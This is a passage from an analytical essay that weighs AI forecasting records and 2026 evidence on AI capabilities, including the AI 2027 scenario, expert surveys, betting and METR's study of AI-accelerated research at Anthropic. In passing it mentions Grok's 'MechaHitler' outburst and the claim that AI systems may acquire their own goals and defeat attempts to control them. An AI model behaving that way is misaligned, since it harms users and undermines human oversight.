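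c log₂(b/a) + (1 − c) log₂((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 10 to 20 per cent gains 0.12 bits if the closing forecast is 25 per cent and loses 0.11 bits if it is 5 per cent. People who repeat the previous forecast get nothing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by swaying the closing forecast.

The last forecaster's answer can be used in place of the true one because that person has seen everyone else's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster then does best by being honest, provided the others are honest too. Their proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. It also requires enough later forecasters to outweigh any attempt to mislead the last one.

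Forecasts of extinction don't fit these assumptions. The forecasters have mostly read the same arguments, and they start from very different credences. A concerned person who expected many sceptics to forecast later would lose money by honestly reporting 20 per cent.

The experimental evidence is thin, and Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their design. Lehmann reviews two trials of similar self-resolving markets. In one, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as in an ordinary market, but so many failed a comprehension check that they may not have noticed the difference between the markets. In the other, which had 78 participants, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

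### An error in a survey of experts

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the chance that expert gave the rapid scenario.

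Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem and persuaded the blogger titotal to write about it. Titotal's post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had confused: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The survey had asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described the second.

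An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then forecast a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or 36 per cent. A forecast of 23 per cent from an expert with the same view of the panel would imply only a 4 per cent chance of rapid progress. We can't correct the published figure this way, because some respondents also misread the question, including one superforecaster who admitted it.

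The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who works there and co-wrote the papers on reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets, defended the question on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. But titotal recommended asking experts directly for their own probability, and then adding a question that can be scored. This design is better because a forecast of a vote combines an expert's view of AI with the expert's view of the voters.

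### Bets on the end of the world

Someone's willingness to bet is often a good test of what they believe, but an ordinary bet on extinction doesn't test this. A person who bets $1,000 that humanity will die out either loses the money or dies before collecting any winnings, so it is sensible for them to refuse the bet however likely they think extinction is.

In bets on whether the world will end, the doubter usually pays first so that the other side can spend the money before any catastrophe. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

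It is tempting to infer that Yudkowsky put the chance of the world ending by 2030 above 50 per cent, but this ignores interest. If p is Yudkowsky's credence and r is the interest rate above inflation, the bet is worth taking when

200 × (1 − p) < 100 × (1 + r)¹³.

With no interest, the bet is worthwhile only if p is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 35 per cent at 2 per cent interest and to 6 per cent at 5 per cent interest. At 5.5 per cent interest, the bet is worthwhile at almost any credence.

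The bet is also hard to interpret because a bank loan would not be repaid after extinction either. If a bank lent Yudkowsky $100 at 3 per cent above inflation, in 2030 he would owe $147 in today's terms, less than the $200 owed to Caplan. Anyone who could get that loan should prefer it, however likely they thought the end of the world was. Accepting worse terms suggests that Yudkowsky either could not get such credit or had another motive, such as taking a public stand. He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's habit of winning bets to save the world.

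Caplan's side of the bet also reveals little. Assuming 2 per cent interest and a one-in-ten chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay, the bet was worth taking for anyone who put the chance of the world ending by 2030 below 28 per cent. Most of the concerned participants in the 2023 project could therefore have taken Caplan's side. Bettors normally guard against default by leaving their stakes with a third party, but then Yudkowsky couldn't have spent the money before 2030. And $100 is so little that publicity or amusement could easily have mattered more to both men than the odds. Larger stakes would reduce that problem but make default a greater concern.

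### What these methods can measure

A judge can use the truth serum to find out whether people say in private what they say in public. The check could matter for employees whose companies profit from optimism, or for campaigners who gain attention by sounding alarmed. Reciprocal scoring can show how well each school knows its rival's views. Bets can expose incoherence if the stakes are large and the judge allows for interest and default. Someone who announces a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 but turns down excellent terms on an advance payment should explain why. A judge can spot some incoherence without any payment, such as a forecast that gives extinction a 5 per cent chance by 2050 and a 3 per cent chance by 2100.

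But two groups could pass all these tests even if one put the risk of catastrophe 167 times as high as the other. The tests compare what people say with what other people say, or with what they themselves will do for money, and neither comparison adds evidence about AI. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The review advises scoring people against real outcomes wherever those exist.

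## Read forecasting records without over-reading them

So many forecasts about AI have resolved that supporters of almost every school can point to a success. Most of these forecasts were about test scores, company revenue and new products, and hardly any were about whether AI is dangerous. A judge therefore has to be careful about what to conclude from a good or bad record.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

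The much-quoted estimates of a 3 and a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

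The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the tournament's third percentile.

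The two groups did differ on AI, however. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
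| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the four would count as only 1.6 independent questions, and the combined ratio would fall to about 5 to 1.

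Even that may give the experts too much credit for understanding AI, because they may simply tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

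Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change formula but not the one that extended the trend.

The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Relying on base rates, as the sceptical forecasters did, works on such questions for the same reason that never forecasting a tornado works on most days. We can't tell from a few calm years how well anyone would anticipate an upheaval. The success of extrapolation also doesn't favour people who expect little to happen, because extending a steep trend gives a forecast of rapid change.

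### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute had hoped to find out whether the best short-range forecasters were more or less worried about long-run risks. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

On these questions, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate participants did not give consistently lower estimates of risk. This undermines a popular argument for the sceptical position, that we should trust the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent because they are unusually accurate. It equally undermines the argument for trusting the experts' 3 per cent because their AI forecasts were better.

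But it doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risks. Anyone's score on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck weakens the correlation that a researcher observes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. Suppose it is 0.3, and the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is −0.25, meaning that better forecasters tend to give lower risk estimates. The researcher should then expect to observe a correlation of about −0.14. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations between −0.15 and 0.15, so the researcher would probably miss a real relationship of this size.

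The participants were also similar in skill, since nearly all were experts or proven forecasters. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find little correlation between height and points scored, although height matters a great deal in basketball. And most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so someone's skill at forecasting, say, the price of hydrogen may reveal little about their judgment of machines that outthink people.

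A survey devoted to AI produced a similar result. The research group Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts about the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and the AI Digest newsletter. Three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, and half expected such machines by 2030. That half scored about the same as those who expected the machines later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

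As a group, these forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. They were too optimistic about a software test (88 per cent forecast, 80.9 actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62 forecast, 82 actual). Their forecasts outside the benchmarks were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks measure little of what matters. This is one reason near-term accuracy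 may not distinguish the schools.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and domain experts gave it 9 per cent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. But only five domain experts answered, so either result will be weak evidence about experts in general.

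### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

Events have also overtaken some forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), discussed earlier. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions in August and September 2025. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The experts gave this a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, as solved by AI in September 2026. If the experts had spread their 20 per cent evenly up to the end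 of 2030, they would have given about 4 per cent to the first year.

They were still closer than most of their colleagues. Todd reports that more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and that their median date was about 2054.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own forecasts with those of experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders. The table gives his main comparisons. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI can complete 80 per cent of the time.

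| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
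| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economic growth and employment | Most: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic. He includes his own failures, such as giving a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly by putting his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also misread percentages. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow at first, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

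The comparison is useful because the panel recorded its forecasts before the results were known. But five of the six rows reflect the same surge in AI capabilities and spending, so they are far from independent tests. The sixth row, which most people forecast correctly, is closest to the normal-technology school's main claim. It is also weak evidence for that school, because hardly anyone expected a large effect so soon.

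Todd's praise for company leaders depends on how late a forecast can be and still count as correct. He suggests that readers who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the front page of an anonymous website, counts a late forecast as a miss. By early September 2026 it had settled five famous forecasts and found one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

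Five forecasts chosen for being attention-grabbing are a poor sample. A one-year delay may not matter to a government preparing for the technology, but a leader who predicts six months for something that takes eighteen is off by a factor of three. Todd also worked out his correction after seeing the results, so a fair test would apply it to the same leaders' next forecasts.

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'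 from 7.50 to 7.89. The larger change was sensible, because events between the surveys had surprised the superforecasters more. It is also a reason not to quote their 2022 figures as their current views.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to early 2026. For each measurable prediction, the team worked out the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65 per cent.

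The results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The team had also expected one American company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, and now estimates the lead at no more than two months.

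Combining such results takes judgment. When the team grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, it got between 58 and 66 per cent. When it counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. Seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the team didn't want one subject to make up nearly half the grade. This is a good reason, and it lowered the team's own grade. But the team gave it after seeing the results, and a less candid team could use the same freedom to raise its grade, so the method of combining results belongs in the original forecast.

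Later in 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of the improvement was real. Todd notes that in the scenario the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But the team had also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring the present pace, but the two estimates then cover different predictions, so a reader can't treat the whole rise from 65 per cent as acceleration.

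A pace of 65 per cent looks like failure only if we treat the scenario as what its authors thought would probably have happened by each date. The scenario's rapid takeoff fills 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. That falls between the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland held when the scenario appeared, which were 2028 and 2031. Events that kept exactly to the scenario's schedule would have moved faster than either man thought likely.

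This arithmetic assumes that the takeoff happens at all. All the predictions graded so far belong to the earlier, more ordinary part of the scenario, which "AI as Normal Technology" does not strongly dispute. The team gave itself its worst result, about 17 per cent of the predicted pace, on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim. The result was that low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Growth since then has been closer to what the team expected than 17 per cent suggests, but the forecast started from too high an estimate.

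Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Within three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029.

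One reason was that new measurements showed METR's time horizon growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that it doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace the engineers from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. At four months per doubling, this reduction moves his date about six months earlier, so perhaps a third of the change came from that one judgment.

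Movement in both directions is mildly reassuring, since forecasters who always move their dates the same way could have predicted their own changes of mind. But the movements are large, and a government shouldn't plan around the exact year of a forecast that moves by more than a year within a few months.

### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

Much of the credibility of *AI 2027* comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the earlier forecast with him year by year.

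He had predicted that by 2025 companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, with several copies checking one another's work. Reasoning models and AI agents closely match this prediction. He also predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He thought safety researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain from betrayal, and then argue about what the results meant. He also expected that AI would not have increased economic growth by 2026.

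Kokotajlo's worst misses were about society. In the scenario, AI propaganda and censorship spread so far that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", though he is unsure how much covert influence goes undetected. He also expected new factories to relieve the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all of them ran late.

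He rejects the conclusion that he overestimates how fast AI changes the world outside computers, and he has a case. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots by 2026, and the number is in the billions. He also predicted no self-driving cars, which was too pessimistic. His errors about society and the physical world therefore ran in both directions, so a simple correction, such as doubling all his dates for social change, is hard to justify.

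Readers should discount Kokotajlo's success somewhat because they probably heard of his scenario only because it was a success. Suppose 1,000 people publish scenarios about technology. Fifty have real skill and a 20 per cent chance of writing a strikingly accurate one, and the other 950 have a 1 per cent chance. On average, about ten skilled authors and ten lucky ones become famous. The chance that an author is skilled is therefore 5 per cent for the whole group and about 50 per cent for those who become famous, which is a large increase but far from proof. Kokotajlo himself says he got lucky with the exact years. But very few people wrote anything so detailed in 2021, and a story with dozens of parts is hard to get right by luck alone.

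The best way to correct for this selection effect is to look at what forecasters predict after they become famous, because nobody selected those forecasts for being right. For Kokotajlo, that means *AI 2027*. Its predictions for the first year and a half have been good, and more accurate than most people's, though they had progress happening faster than it did.

### The records of sceptics

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT, published predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that the predictions have held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

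Brooks had expected that a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house by 2025, but none did. He has seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, including the steps. Robot hands have improved very slowly. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of work already published. Language models fit this prediction, since the key paper appeared in 2017, though Brooks says he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

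Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" some year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a sceptic who made only predictions of this kind would keep a perfect record as long as nothing happened. A forecaster deserves credit for them only where other people expected the event sooner. Brooks deserves a good deal of credit, because in 2018 many companies were promising driverless cars within a few years.

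Brooks also grades his own forecasts. He has a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened on their own but depend on human help that the companies don't disclose. The distinction is useful. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions because they sent remote staff too many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But Brooks decides when the category applies. He counts his forecast of a conversational agent with long-term memory as a failure, though another grader might have accepted the memory features that chatbots already had.

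Brooks's record supports the normal-technology school's claim that deployment lags behind invention, at least for machines that have to move around among people. It is little evidence about mathematics, programming or AI research, because he made few dated predictions about them. His newest prediction about language models is that those able to explain their outputs will be "key" to good deployments, but he gives no way to grade it.

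In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu examined Zitron's record because Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. From 2024 to 2025, revenue rose from $165 billion to $201 billion at Meta, from $350 billion to $403 billion at Google's parent company, and from $262 billion to $305 billion at Microsoft. All three grew faster still in the first half of 2026.

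Luu checks Zitron's reasons as well as his results, because he grants that someone could have the same record with sensible reasons that didn't work out. Zitron's evidence about Meta was a fall in Facebook's users reported by an outside tracking firm, but Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. Even a real fall would not have shown that the business was shrinking. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, another blogger's summary, says that Luu found "one wrong prediction after another".

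This is a fair reason to ignore Zitron on company finances, but not to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor or the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and would expect it to make somebody a lot of money, and the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't depend on Meta's decline. Critics of a school naturally pick its most quotable supporter, but Zitron's errors don't count against every sceptic any more than Musk's count against *AI 2027*.

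Self-grading is a problem for sceptics and believers alike. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted in December 2022 that AI would produce a flood of misinformation, and he writes in *A brief update* that it has arrived. Kokotajlo, on the believers' side, made a similar prediction in 2021 and marks it as a miss. Both may be honest, and they had somewhat different harms in mind, but neither had said how much misinformation would make the prediction correct.

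### Credit for capabilities and credit for danger

A judge who distrusts the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction because of their errors about AI progress would raise it only slightly by correcting those errors alone. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave about a 75 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. If they became certain of this but kept the same view of how dangerous AGI would be, their estimate of extinction would rise from 0.38 per cent to about 0.5 per cent (0.38/0.75), still only a sixth of the AI experts' 3 per cent.

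This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions. Faster progress might also make AGI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare, and a superforecaster who accepts that should raise the estimate further. But the two groups disagree mainly about what would happen after AGI arrived, and test scores and Olympiad medals are poor evidence about that.

The same limit applies to *AI 2027*, which made few predictions about bad behaviour that anyone can check so far. One was that in 2025 no chatbot would behave as outrageously as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless a user encouraged it. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project calls this a potential counterexample because users had only partly prompted it. If it counts, the scenario was slightly too optimistic about safety in its first year. Either way, a single ambiguous incident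 can't test the claim that AI systems will one day acquire their own goals and defeat attempts to control them.

The default-catastrophe school has no comparable scorecard, because its leaders have published few dated forecasts. Yudkowsky's supporters remember that he forecast the Olympiad result better than Christiano did. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers his earlier career and suggests a pattern of dramatic and overconfident beliefs about technology, but it says that it aims to draw attention to the negative side. A fair record would include all his forecasts, even the dull ones. Most of those would still concern how fast technology advances, which his thesis about extinction doesn't depend on.

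## Weigh evidence on capabilities, automated research and economic uptake

The evidence from 2026 concerns AI itself as well as the people who forecast it. A judge can estimate a Bayes factor for each observation by comparing it with what the imminent-superintelligence and normal-technology schools had led people to expect. Neither school gave probabilities for most of these events beforehand, so the size of every update is a judgment, and readers who know the schools better can substitute their own figures.

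### Benchmarks and real work

In their joint essay for Asterisk, both teams accepted that AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with a single system and without tuning it for each test.

Progress has been at least as fast as that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Even Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who works at METR, underestimated the pace. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could complete about half of those that take five hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities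 (again)* (2026) reports that by early March a newer model had reached about twelve hours.

That last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks and few of the remaining ones were long enough to test it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

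Both schools expected AI to exhaust the benchmarks, so seeing it do so has a Bayes factor of about 1. They disagree about how far high scores exaggerate AI's usefulness, and Hong (2026) provides some new evidence on that in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

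In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap between benchmark results and figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that on 1 September 2026 the best models could complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length that OpenAI's figures support (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length that Google's support (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

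These ratios probably overstate the gap. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from other test scores. Employees also give AI some tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam lists and answers. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, nobody could complete 80 per cent of them, however short they were. But even a tenfold gap would matter, because *AI 2027* treats some of these benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It had also expected a gap, but a smaller one. A fair factor is perhaps 1.5 in favour of the normal-technology school.

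### Mathematics

Both teams also predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably be unable to discover new science independently. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Early 2029 is more than two years away, but AI is unlikely to lose an ability it already has, so a judge can already ask whether the prediction has failed.

The answer depends on what the teams meant by "independently" and "science", and they defined neither. The proofs are new knowledge that the best mathematicians had failed to produce for generations, so they should count as discoveries. But people posed both problems, and Bernhard Riemann stated his in 1859. Mathematics is also unusual because an AI can check each step of a proof without waiting for an experiment. Biologists and chemists have to decide which questions are worth asking and then test their answers by experiment. It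 is fairest to say that the prediction has failed for mathematics and remains open for the experimental sciences.

The failure counts more against the normal-technology school, because *AI 2027* held the shared expectation less firmly. The median dates for strong AGI behind *AI 2027* imply a substantial chance of AI scientists by early 2029. Suppose *AI 2027* gave 35 per cent and Narayanan and Kapoor gave 15. A clear failure would then favour *AI 2027* by 2.3 to 1. Since the failure is only partial, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 seems right for the question of how soon AI will be able to do research.

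For the larger question of whether AI is a normal technology, the factor should be closer to 1.1. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI will require slow feedback from the real world, and mathematics needs such feedback less than any other field. A new medicine would be much stronger evidence against their view if an AI had chosen the disease, planned the experiments and interpreted the results.

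The proofs also support a view that neither team stated, that AI will become brilliant at problems with checkable answers but stay mediocre at ordinary office work. Judges who reserved some probability for a catch-all hypothesis should move a little of it to this view.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The speed of AI research matters most, because the *AI 2027* team's whole argument depends on AI greatly increasing it. But both teams wrote in their joint essay that, until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would accelerate, "but not dramatically so".

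Anthropic gave METR inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

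METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

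METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

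Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. The case for the 80 per cent figure therefore rests largely on METR's word. METR has given readers some reason to trust it. It published its complaint about the redactions while acknowledging that such criticism could lead to it losing access in future, and it disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined.

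Another weakness is that the public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument hard to defend. The distinction matters because a single jump would not imply that progress will also be fast next year.

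### What a doubling would imply

Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. The argument has three steps.

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
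2. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that treats the two as equally important,

   pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays on its old path, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. By now it might need to be about tenfold.

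Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. That is close to the estimate from the model in step 2, but people may overrate how much a tool helps them, and the model is a convenient simplification. Anyone who finds it incredible that Anthropic's researchers now get ten days' work done in a day should doubt either that progress has doubled or that AI is the main cause.

The finding surprised even people who expected an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet in their own forecasting model, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance, even with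 Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

### Agents working alone

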